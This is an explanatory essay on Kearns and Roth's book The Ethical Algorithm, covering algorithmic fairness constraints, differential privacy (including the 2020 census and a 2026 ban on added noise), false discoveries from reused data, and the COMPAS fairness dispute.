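# The Ethical Algorithm (2019) by Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth

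## The book and the procedure it proposes

*The Ethical Algorithm: The Science of Socially Aware Algorithm Design* is a book for general readers by Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that designers can define values such as privacy and fairness precisely and build them into algorithms as conditions the algorithms must meet. Oxford University Press published the book in the United States on 1 November 2019. The 232-page British hardback followed on 23 January 2020.

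Kearns works on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which computers derive rules from data, and co-wrote a textbook on its theory. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notice *Ethical Algorithm* (2020) lists Roth's fields as data privacy, fairness, game theory and machine learning. Roth had also written a book with Cynthia Dwork on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output of an analysis would be almost equally likely without any one person's data. In the Carnegie Council podcast *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), Kearns said their work on fairness had begun about five years earlier.

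Kearns and Roth wrote the book partly in reply to other popular books. In a talk in New York in November 2019, Kearns praised several of these for describing the damage that algorithms do, but found that they offered few remedies beyond better laws and closer monitoring. The book is meant for readers with no technical training and contains no equations, though Kearns and Roth say in *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), a summary for fellow researchers, that they tried to explain the main ideas "without undue dilution".

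The book has five chapters. The first covers privacy, and the second covers fairness in predictive models. The third applies game theory to services such as navigation apps, where each driver's best route can make everyone's journey longer. The fourth explains how researchers can make false discoveries by repeatedly analyzing the same data. The last covers interpretability, morality and the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might escape human control.

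### How a lender trains a model

Kearns and Roth define an algorithm as "a precisely specified series of instructions" for a concrete task, as quoted in Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024). Programmers write some algorithms by hand, such as the one that finds the shortest route on a map. The book is mostly about models, which are algorithms that a computer derives from past data to make predictions or decisions.

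Kearns's usual example is a lender that starts with records of its past loans. Each record shows what the lender knew about the borrower, which may include social media activity bought from another company, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender then chooses an objective, which is the quantity to maximize in training. This is usually accuracy, so the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible on the old records. The model makes a mistake when it approves someone who defaulted or rejects someone who repaid.

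A training program next searches a vast family of candidate models, such as neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. It keeps the model that makes the fewest mistakes, and the lender uses that model on new applicants. People write the search program, but the search produces the lending rule, so nobody decides how many years in a job an applicant should have.

### Why competent engineering does harm

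On the book's publication day, in Marketplace's *The challenges around creating an “ethical algorithm”* (2019), Kearns blamed most algorithmic misbehaviour on a "singular focus on accuracy". Training compares candidate models only on the objective, so any property the objective omits is left to chance. Suppose one model makes 79 mistakes per 1,000 loans and another makes 80. The first rejects creditworthy minority applicants far more often than other creditworthy applicants, while the second rejects the two groups at much closer rates. Training for accuracy alone selects the first because it makes one fewer mistake per 1,000 loans.

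Models trained to minimize total error tend to be less accurate for minorities. As Kearns and Roth explain in their summary, a small group contributes little to the total number of mistakes. When no single model fits two groups well, the one with the lowest total error will fit the larger group. Standard training can also harm privacy, because it often leaves details of individual records in the model in a form that outsiders can recover.

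In *To Improve Algorithms, Embed Human Principles Into Code*, an excerpt adapted from the book, Kearns and Roth (2019) write that highly trained engineers built the best-known systems by applying well-understood principles. They trace the problems to those principles, so the problems can arise without a bigoted or careless programmer. Roth therefore expects little from codes of conduct. At a public conversation in Washington, transcribed in Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), a computer scientist who had become a psychotherapist pointed out that counsellors must follow an ethical code and programmers need not. Roth answered that signing a code would not solve the problem, since an engineer who makes a small change to a news feed can hardly foresee its effects.

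The diagnosis rests on cases that researchers and journalists have uncovered, and Kearns and Roth give no count of them. One of their favourite cases also fits it imperfectly. Many American hospitals used a model to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict medical costs, because cost data were easier to get than health data. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the model underestimated their needs. Kearns told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that anyone working on these issues would have worried from the start about using cost as a stand-in for health. The designers may have trained the model perfectly well, but their choice of what to predict was a mistake that a better-informed team could have avoided.

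### The hammer

Some people who heard the book's title thought it was a contradiction. They saw an algorithm as a tool like a hammer, and if someone hits a person with a hammer, whoever swung it is to blame.

Kearns and Roth give two reasons in the excerpt. People let algorithms make decisions without a human in between, and many algorithms are so complex that their own designers cannot predict what they will do. In the New York talk, Kearns illustrated the second reason with a lending model. Its designer would have to run the model to find out whether it will approve a certain application, or whether it turns down creditworthy Black applicants more often than white ones. In an interview that Gwyneth Shaw reports in *The Human Driver*, Roth said that the harms are several steps removed from the engineers.

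Kearns and Roth draw slightly different conclusions from this. Kearns said in the talk that algorithmic decisions have a moral character that cannot be attributed to the designer or the user. Roth told Knowledge at Wharton that algorithms do not really have a moral character, and that people need to learn to specify what they want from them. Roth's version is easier to defend. A designer who cannot predict a model's behaviour can still test it before using it, as Kearns's own imagined designer proposes to do, and a lender that skips the test can be held responsible for that choice. Kearns seems to accept this in the Carnegie Council podcast, where he insists that people remain in control of algorithms and must answer for them. The comparison still shows that good intentions in the person using the tool are not enough, and that the tool's design deserves attention too.

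### From a value to a choice

Kearns and Roth propose a remedy with five steps. The first is to name the value at stake, which for the lender might be fairness between racial groups.

The next step is to define that value so exactly that a computer can measure it. In the lending case, which Kearns went through at Brookings, one first decides which group to protect and then what counts as harm to it. If the harm is refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid, the measure is the false rejection rate, the share of qualified people in a group whom the model turns down. A lender can compute it only from past borrowers, because nobody knows whether the people it sent away would have repaid. Other definitions are possible, and some conflict. Kearns sees a benefit in the exercise even when it doesn't lead to code. He told Akst, who interviewed him for Penn's alumni magazine, that precision often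 exposes flaws in people's intuitions about privacy and fairness.

Step three turns the definition into a constraint, a condition that the model must meet while it pursues its objective. In place of "find the model with the fewest mistakes", the instruction becomes:

minimise error(*m*) over all models *m*, subject to |FRR₁(*m*) − FRR₂(*m*)| ≤ *g*

Here FRR₁ and FRR₂ are the false rejection rates of the two groups, and *g* is the largest gap between them that the lender will tolerate. Kearns calls *g* a knob. At zero the rates must be identical, at 5 percentage points they may differ by up to that amount, and at 100 the constraint has no effect. Training a model under such a constraint is harder than ordinary training, but Kearns told the Brookings audience that it is well within the abilities of the people who already build such models.

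The fourth step is to solve the problem repeatedly with the knob at different settings and plot the results. This gives the trade-off curve, also called a Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy attainable at each level of fairness. To continue the invented figures, suppose that the lowest attainable number of mistakes per 1,000 loans is 79 when the permitted gap is 20 points, 80 at 10 points, 84 at 5 points and 95 at zero. Narrowing the gap from 20 points to 10 adds only one mistake, while narrowing it from 5 points to zero adds 11. Suppose too that the lender's present model makes 90 mistakes with a gap of 12 points. The model with a 10-point gap is both more accurate and fairer, so the lender should replace its present model, whatever anyone thinks fairness is worth. Kearns showed real curves of this kind for three data sets, including one on repeat offending and another on school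 performance.

The curve can never slope the other way, because the constraint only removes models from the search, and the best of those left cannot beat the best of the full set. But this holds only for the lender's stated objective, measured on the lender's data. At Brookings, Roth admitted that researchers like him and Kearns may talk about trade-offs too much. In the hospital case, better data on patients' health could have made the model both fairer and more accurate. Kearns added that somebody would still have to pay to collect the data.

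Last, someone has to choose a point on the curve. "This is where science has to stop and policy has to start," Kearns said in New York. Roth's example was the US Census Bureau, which had decided to protect the statistics from its 2020 census with differential privacy. A committee would have to look at plots of privacy against accuracy and settle on a number.

### Who does which part

Scientists therefore write the constraint into the training and compute the curve, while society, or the people with a stake in the particular use, decides which value matters, whom to protect and where on the curve to settle. Scientists also propose definitions of that value and work out their consequences, but the choice among them is, as Kearns put it at Brookings, "firmly in the human domain".

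In practice the line is less clear, as Kearns acknowledged in the Carnegie Council podcast. He said that a fairly small number of specialists were picking the definitions, and that it would be valuable to know whether society agreed with them. He and his colleagues had made a small start by showing people pairs of criminal records and asking whether the two people described deserved similar risk scores. The answers varied widely, and Kearns noted that some people's idea of fairness would reduce accuracy much more than others'.

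It is also unclear who "society" is when a company owns the model. Kearns told Akst that people such as political leaders and philosophers should make these judgements. But *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help* (2019), an article by Kearns and Roth for a Scientific American blog, includes executives and companies among those who will have to choose, and says that better algorithms depend mainly on whether technology companies have the will. A firm that would lose advertising revenue by moving along the curve has an obvious reason to stay where it is, and plotting the curve does not remove that reason.

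### Which values are ready

The procedure can start only once a value has a usable definition, and some values are much closer to having one than others. In the New York talk, Kearns showed a slide with the names of values in shades of grey, darker where research had advanced further. Privacy was the darkest, because researchers had largely settled on differential privacy as its definition and knew how to build it into many computations. Fairness came second. Accountability, interpretability and morality were much paler, which Kearns stressed reflected how little researchers knew about them, not their importance.

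How far fairness research lags behind privacy research is uncertain. At Brookings, Roth suggested 20 years. Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, a policy paper by Kearns and Roth, says perhaps 15, and their summary for researchers says a decade or so. The gap may not close with time. In getAbstract's *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political* (2020), Roth predicted that fairness would always have several competing definitions, however mature the research became. Kearns did not think that interpretability, the degree to which a given audience can understand how a model reaches its outputs, had even one good technical definition.

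### Better code and the law

The publisher's publicity makes the book sound more hostile to regulation than its authors are. According to the description of *The Ethical Algorithm* at O'Reilly, an online bookseller and library, laws, regulations and watchdog groups "have proven woefully inadequate". The version on the website of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where Kearns is an external professor, adds "on their own", which changes the sentence from a dismissal of the law to a claim that the law needs help.

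Kearns and Roth hold the milder view. Roth told Shaw before publication that regulation has an important role but is "woefully insufficient" alone, and Kearns said in New York that they were not proposing technical fixes in place of institutional ones. They argue for starting with the code largely because it is faster. Laws take years, whereas a company can retrain a model now, and no army of regulators could check online advertisements for discrimination in real time, as the two wrote in Scientific American. By the time of their Brookings policy paper, they were asking for more regulation, including agencies with the staff and legal power to test companies' models directly.

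## Making a data analysis private

Most companies that promise privacy rely on anonymization, which means deleting names and making other fields less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with a ten-year band. Kearns argued in his New York talk that anonymization can't be fixed. The usual standard for it is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of apparently harmless details in the data, such as sex, birth date and ZIP code, to match at least *k* people. A University of Washington lesson illustrates this standard with a table from the book.

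In the mid-1990s Massachusetts released the hospital records of state employees without their names, and Governor William Weld assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for his record in the data, which still gave each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. She paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived, which listed the same details with each voter's name. By her account, six voters shared Weld's birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. *The algorithmic trade-off between accuracy and ethics* (2020), strategy+business' review of the book, recounts that she found the matching hospital record and sent it to his office. Finding a person's record in supposedly anonymous data by combining it with other data is called re-identification. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones later objected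 that the roll left out unregistered residents, so it could not by itself have proved that the record was Weld's.

Coarser birth dates would have stopped Sweeney, but Kearns used an invented example to show why coarsening is not enough. Suppose you know that your neighbour Rebecca is 55 and has been a patient at two local hospitals, both of which have released coarsened records. At the first, two records fit her, one for a patient with HIV and one for a patient with colitis. At the second, three records fit, and HIV is the only diagnosis that appears in both sets, so the two releases together reveal that she has HIV, though neither does alone.

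A hospital that checks its own release for k-anonymity still can't check data that others hold or will publish later. Those data don't have to be sensitive. Kearns told the Carnegie Council podcast that 30 or fewer innocuous facts, such as a person's car, birthplace and favourite film, can single out one person in the whole American population.

### A promise about one record

To find a better definition of privacy, Kearns began with the strongest promise he could think of, that no analysis using your data will ever harm you. He then used the 1950s research on smoking to show that this promise is too strong. A smoker lets researchers include his medical record in a study. The researchers find a link between smoking and lung cancer, and his insurer, which knows that he smokes, raises his premium. The study has harmed him, so the promise would have forbidden it. Yet the researchers would have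 found the same link without his record, since any large enough collection of records shows it.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, therefore asks only that any given output be almost equally likely with or without the smoker's record. In symbols, let *M* be the analysis, *D* and *D*′ two data sets that differ in one person's record, and *S* any set of possible outputs. Then *M* is differentially private if, for every choice of *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

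Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is 0, the output cannot depend on anybody's data, which makes the analysis useless. At 0.1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. If the smoker had a 5% chance of a higher premium without taking part, taking part could raise it to about 5.5%. When ε is 1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The analysis has to involve chance, because a fixed calculation that gave different answers for *D* and *D*′ would break the inequality.

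The inequality holds regardless of what a snooper already knows, including any voter rolls or hospital files they own. Processing the output further can't weaken the guarantee, but repeated analyses do, because their epsilons add up. Two studies with an epsilon of 0.5 each have a combined epsilon of 1. An organization that keeps answering questions about the same people must therefore limit the total epsilon, often called a privacy budget.

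In their summary, Kearns and Roth call the result plausible deniability. Someone who runs any statistical test on the output can do little better than guess whether a particular person's data went into it.

### A survey with coins

Kearns and Roth use a survey with coin flips to explain how noise can protect people while leaving the average intact. The survey is a version of a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. The researcher asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

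Suppose 10,000 people take part and the true rate is 30%. About 5,000 get heads, of whom 1,500 say yes. The other 5,000 answer at random, which adds 2,500 yeses. The researcher expects 4,000 in all and can work backwards, because the share of yeses is half the true rate plus a quarter:

true rate = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30

A person whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is ln 3, about 1.1. If someone knows that the true answer is yes for 30% of people and hears one respondent say yes, they should raise their estimate that this answer is true to 56%. The response therefore reveals a meaningful amount about the respondent, who can still attribute it to the coin.

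This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the 10,000 people are a random sample, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with a little under half a point for a truthful survey. With 100 people it is about 10 points, so the researcher can learn very little from an estimate of 30%. To match a truthful survey's precision at this true rate, the researcher needs between four and five times as many respondents.

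### How much noise, and who adds it

The definition does not specify a value for epsilon. Kearns thought this was correct because the right value depends on what is at stake, and people may want far more noise in their medical records than in their phone statistics.

His phone example was Apple, which collects figures on how long people use each app. Each phone adds a random number to its figure before reporting it, so seven hours of the game Angry Birds might become 12 hours or even minus 1. Over 100 million phones, the errors nearly cancel. Users don't have to trust Apple with their true figures, because it never receives them, but they do have to trust its choice of epsilon. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined Apple's code for Mac computers and calculated that it allowed an epsilon of up to 16 a day, which makes the factor e^ε nearly 9 million. Apple disputed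 their analysis.

Alternatively, a trusted organization can collect true answers, compute the statistic and add noise once, which is far more accurate. To count the yeses among 10,000 people at the survey's epsilon of 1.1, the organization can add noise that is typically about one person, while the survey's coin flips alone produce an error of about 87 people. But the organization then holds everyone's real answers, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

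### Facts about groups

Both arrangements protect what only a person's own record could reveal. They don't protect what an analyst can learn from other people's data, as the insurer did about smokers. Roth gave getAbstract the example of the retailer Target, which worked out from a young woman's purchases that she was pregnant, before her family knew, because her shopping resembled that of other customers. A differentially private model could learn that pattern too.

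The book's main example is Strava, a fitness service whose users upload their running routes. In November 2017 it published a map of all its users' activity, based on three trillion GPS points according to strategy+business. Strava had few users in Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and nearly all of them were on military bases, so the map revealed soldiers' regular movements. Differential privacy could have hidden whether any one soldier went running, but the map would still have shown the bases.

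A differential privacy guarantee that holds at ε for one person holds only at *k*ε for a group of *k* people. With ε at 0.1, the presence of five joggers can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.65. For 200 joggers the limit is about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. Differential privacy might therefore have hidden a very small outpost.

Kearns preferred the example of the Golden State Killer, whose relatives had put their DNA on a genealogy site. A retired detective uploaded the killer's DNA, found several cousins and used them to narrow the search. No privacy guarantee about the killer's own data could have prevented this, because his relatives' DNA contained much of the same information.

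### The 2020 census

Kearns called the 2020 US census a "moonshot" test of differential privacy. In earlier censuses, the Census Bureau swapped some households between neighbourhoods before publishing its tables. Roth objected that swapping worked only while the Bureau kept the details secret, so outsiders could not calculate how much error it caused. With differential privacy, the Bureau could publish both the method and the amount of noise it added.

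The Bureau also had evidence that the old protection was weak. Its staff had reconstructed individual records from the counts in its published 2010 tables, then matched them with commercial data. They reported correctly identifying 17% of the population, about 52 million people. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that random guessing would have reproduced many of the reconstructed records.

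In June 2021 the Bureau settled on an epsilon of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for facts about people and 2.47 for housing. Its last trial version had used 12.2. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that experts had feared the noise would distort the data and that the Bureau made changes in response. In the worst case, an epsilon of 17.14 allows a factor of e^17.14, or about 28 million, which gives almost no protection. A typical person's exposure is probably much smaller because the Bureau spread the total over many tables and levels of geography, but it had clearly given the most weight to users' demand for accuracy.

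The Bureau published each state's total population without noise. Errors matter more for smaller areas, and for single blocks they can be absurd. In 2022 *The New York Times* found a Chicago block that officially had 14 residents but consisted entirely of a bend in the river. In a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, Christopher Kenny and colleagues made the first independent comparison of the new method with swapping and found the two about equally accurate. Both methods' errors were generally no greater than those a census makes anyway, though they could be substantial for places with few people.

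That result weakens the harshest criticism but doesn't refute it. Columbia Gorge News reported that Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy organization, wrote in April 2026 that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". The Census Bureau had defended differential privacy in a brief as "the best science available" and pointed out that it had used statistical noise for decades. Swapping had also altered the data for small places, but nobody outside the bureau could see by how much.

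The critics won on 4 June 2026, when the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, issued an order titled *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It forbids added noise in any statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression, which means withholding figures, as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, which are invented records that preserve the statistics of the real ones. Kearns had hoped to help the Bureau produce synthetic data.

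So the government has returned to a method that Kearns considers broken. His hospital example doesn't transfer directly, because it involved individual records and a census publishes mostly counts. Counts for large areas reveal less about anyone, but many overlapping tables can pin down individual records, as the Bureau's own attack suggested. Coarsening provides no measure of how close the tables are to doing so, so the way to be safe is to publish less. The Association of Public Data Users makes this point in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) and warns that rural places could lose usable figures. In Kansas alone, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. The group adds that rounding is often less accurate than modern methods of adding noise.

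As of early December 2026, the design of the 2030 census is unsettled. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and invite comments. Its July 2025 operational plan, which predates the order, also schedules a dress rehearsal for 2028. The 2020 figures stand, although Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has proposed republishing them without differential privacy and without noncitizens, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026).

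The order already affects the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey. The Bureau released the first estimates under the new policy on 29 October, as the Census State Data Centers (2026) noted. The Census Bureau (2026) plans to release the more detailed five-year estimates in January 2027 and expects to finish moving the survey to permitted methods by 2029.

### Training language models privately

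Noise can also protect the people whose data are used to train a neural network. Ordinary training adjusts the model in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of examples. The private version limits how much any single example can affect a step, then adds random noise to the batch's total. Kearns said that this provably satisfies differential privacy.

In September 2025, Google used VaultGemma, a language model with a billion adjustable numbers, to measure how much private training reduces performance. Google trained it privately from the start, with epsilon at no more than 2. VaultGemma correctly answered about 11% of the questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, answered about 40%. On hard multiple-choice science questions, VaultGemma scored 26% and Gemma 3 scored 38%, where guessing would score about 25%. Gemma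 3 was also trained with newer methods, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. Google estimated that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization when Google's researchers gave it the openings of passages from its training data and checked whether it would continue them word for word. Its privacy guarantee covers any single passage of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If a secret about someone appears in many passages, the protection weakens, as it does for a group of joggers.

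The researchers also found that private training works better with a smaller model and much larger batches than usual, because the same noise does less damage when spread over more examples. A developer who wants both privacy and accuracy needs more data, as with the survey, and also more computing power.

### False findings from reused data

Differential privacy can also limit the false discoveries that the book's fourth chapter describes, even when the data doesn't need to be kept secret. Scientists commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist. The probability that every test correctly finds nothing is 0.95^20, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the researcher publishes only that result, the paper will look sound because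 readers won't know about the other 19 tests.

Researchers who choose their tests in advance can use an old remedy: divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive falls just below 5%. This fails when a researcher looks at the first results before deciding what to test next, because the tests they would have run had the data looked different must also be counted. It also fails when hundreds of teams share one data set and nobody tracks the total number of tests. In their summary, Kearns and Roth describe the chapter's subject as adaptive data analysis, the study of this problem, but do not prescribe a particular procedure.

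*The reusable holdout*, which Roth, Dwork and four colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, uses differential privacy to guard against false findings that come from accidents of a particular sample. A differentially private analysis hardly changes when one record changes, so it cannot depend much on those accidents, and its answers should be close to those from a fresh sample.

Their procedure splits the data in two. The analyst explores the first part freely but can check ideas against the second, the holdout, only through a program. If the two parts give roughly the same figure, the program reports the one from the first part. Otherwise, it reports the holdout's figure with some noise added. In a simulation with purely random data, where no model could truly do better than 50%, an analyst who reused an ordinary holdout appeared to reach more than 60% accuracy. With the noisy program,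 the reported figure stayed near 50%.

The program lets researchers answer more questions with the same data. If they set aside fresh data for every question, the amount they need grows in proportion to the number of questions. With well-chosen noise, it grows roughly with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many questions require about ten times as much data. Researchers still have to correct for 20 planned tests, and the program cannot fix a biased sample.

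## Making a predictive model fair

In his New York talk, Kearns imagined a college that trains a model to predict which applicants will succeed, using only their high school grades and scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test. Most of the college's past students came from a wealthy majority, and slightly under half of them succeeded. The rest came from a small minority, and exactly half of them succeeded. The minority students were no less prepared for college, but their SAT scores were consistently lower because they couldn't afford coaching or to retake the test.

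On a chart of grades against SAT scores, one line separates the majority applicants who would succeed from those who would fail, with few mistakes. A lower line separates the minority applicants with no mistakes. If a college trains a single line to make the fewest mistakes overall, the line fits the majority because it has more applicants, and the model rejects every qualified minority applicant.

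### Circles and Squares

In a simplified, invented example, a lender has records of 900 Circles and 100 Squares, with a single score for each person. Half of each group is creditworthy. Creditworthy Circles score 600 to 699, and other Circles score 500 to 599. Creditworthy Squares score 500 to 599, and other Squares score 400 to 499. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The lender approves everyone at or above a single cut-off.

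| Cut-off | Circles wrongly approved | Squares wrongly rejected | Error | Gap in false rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 100 points |
| 550 | 225 | 25 | 25% | 50 points |
| 500 | 450 | 0 | 45% | 0 |

Training for accuracy alone selects a cut-off of 600, which rejects every creditworthy Square. Lowering the cut-off by one point narrows the gap by one percentage point and adds four mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The trade-off curve is therefore a straight line, and at its fair end, a cut-off of 500, the lender's decisions are little more accurate than a coin toss. The lender also approves every Circle who will default and no Square who will, because the constraint covers only false rejections.

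With separate cut-offs of 600 for Circles and 500 for Squares, the lender makes no mistakes and has no gap. The trade-off in the table exists only because the lender had to use one cut-off for everyone. Real groups overlap far more than these do, so separate cut-offs will rarely remove every mistake, but they can make a model both more accurate and fairer.

### Hiding race from the model

Kearns and Roth oppose hiding race from a model partly because the model must then apply one rule to everyone. They also argue that hiding race rarely works. Kearns pointed out that a person's ZIP code, car and choice of computer all help to predict race. His alternative was "Use any data that you want. Don't racially discriminate."

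Separate cut-offs face a legal obstacle. Kearns said that many laws forbid using race as an input to a model, and a model needs that input to apply a different cut-off to each race. In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race. Ben Green notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would often be illegal for this reason.

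The law has a moral intuition behind it. A Circle with a score of 550 could complain that a Square with the same score got a loan. In the example, the lender could rightly answer that the Circle would have defaulted and the Square would have repaid. With real data, the lender could say only that Squares with that score repay more often than Circles do, and the rejected Circle might have repaid.

Someone in Kearns's audience asked whether a designer who is legally barred from using race as an input may still use it in the constraint. The question matters because the single cut-off of 500 requires group labels only during training, not when a new applicant arrives. Kearns replied that the laws were a bad idea, but didn't say whether they would allow race in the constraint.

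### Equal approvals or equal mistakes

The lender could instead aim for statistical parity, which means approving both groups at about the same rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects this definition to the US four-fifths rule, a guideline under which regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's.

With separate cut-offs, the lender in the example satisfies both definitions, because half of each group is creditworthy. Suppose instead that only 20 of the 100 Squares are creditworthy. A perfect model would then approve 50% of Circles and 20% of Squares. Its false rejection rate would be zero for both groups, but its approval rates would differ by 30 percentage points. To close that gap, the lender would have to lend to Squares who will default or turn away Circles who would repay. Kearns and Roth warn in their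 Brookings policy paper that equal approval rates generally conflict with equal false rejection rates.

A lender could also satisfy statistical parity carelessly, by approving the best half of the Circles and a random half of the Squares. But statistical parity doesn't depend on records of who repaid, which may be missing or biased. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

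### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a program called COMPAS, made by Northpointe, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe replied that about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend, so the label meant the same thing for both races.

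Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova explained how this could be so with a formula that holds for any group:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
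- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk. It is the courtroom counterpart of a lender's false rejection rate.

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the model labels 40 of them high risk. Those 40 must be 80% of everyone with the label, so the model has labelled 10 of the 50 non-reoffenders too, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, only 20 people reoffend. The model labels 16 of them and 4 of the 80 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 5%.

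The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive it in the first group. The model could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keep PPV at 0.8 only by missing 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalize all three of PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate across groups.

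In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 Broward County defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been equal for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

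The base rates may be inaccurate. Kearns and Roth point out that arrests are a stand-in for crime, and that heavier policing of Black citizens can inflate their arrest rates. A model could then satisfy either side's definition of fairness when tested on arrest data and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

### Fair to each group, unfair to their overlap

A model with equal approval rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, can still treat Black women badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues illustrate this in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) with a population split evenly by race and sex, and a hypothetical model that approves every Black man and every white woman but no one else. The model approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women or white men.

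Adding a constraint for each combination of attributes is impractical, because 20 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations. A designer also cannot require equality for every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only groups defined by a simple rule about protected attributes. They also give less weight to small groups, by multiplying the gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of all cases that are in the group and truly negative. If that share is 10%, a 25-point gap counts as an unfairness of 0.025.

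They train the model through a game between two programs. In each round, the Learner chooses a model that makes few mistakes and incurs low penalties for unfairness to the groups found so far. The Auditor then searches for the group that the Learner's models, taken together, treat most unequally, and adds it to the list. Thousands of rounds produce a collection of models, one of which is picked at random for each decision.

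Kearns and colleagues proved that the game leads to the most accurate model that meets the constraint, provided that both programs search perfectly. They also proved that the Auditor's search is computationally infeasible in the worst case. In their experiments, both programs used ordinary regression, which is fast but not guaranteed to search perfectly.

The first experiment used records of 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes that mostly described their racial makeup. The model predicted which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a model that always predicted "no" would be wrong 30% of the time. Along the trade-off curve, error rose from 12% at an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% at zero unfairness.

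In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues added data on law students, school pupils and adults' incomes. On the crime data, they cut unfairness from 0.026 to under 0.005, while error rose from 12% to 16%. They describe such increases in error as mild, although this one means a third more mistakes. On the pupils' data, they eliminated the unfairness that the Auditor could find, and error rose by about 2 points.

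They also trained models to be fair on one attribute at a time. On three of the four data sets (all but the law student data), these models were much less fair to combined groups than models trained with the Auditor, so the problem also occurs in real data.

In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues measured both error and fairness on the training data, so the results may be worse for new cases. On the income data, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The Auditor could also have missed unfair groups, so for the crime data they exhaustively checked 400 groups defined by just two attributes. The worst unfairness among them fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028.

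### What an audit needs

The Auditor uses only each person's protected attributes, the model's decision and the true outcome, not the model's code or its unprotected inputs. An outsider can measure error rates in the same way, as the Brookings paper points out about COMPAS. ProPublica could compare false positive rates because it had the scores and could find out who had been arrested again.

True outcomes are often the hardest data to get. With a cut-off of 600, the lender never lends to a Square, so it never discovers that half of them would repay, and its records would show no false rejections. To find them, an auditor would need repayment data from another lender, or the lender would have to approve some low-scoring applicants as an experiment. An audit for statistical parity doesn't need true outcomes, only the decisions and each applicant's group.

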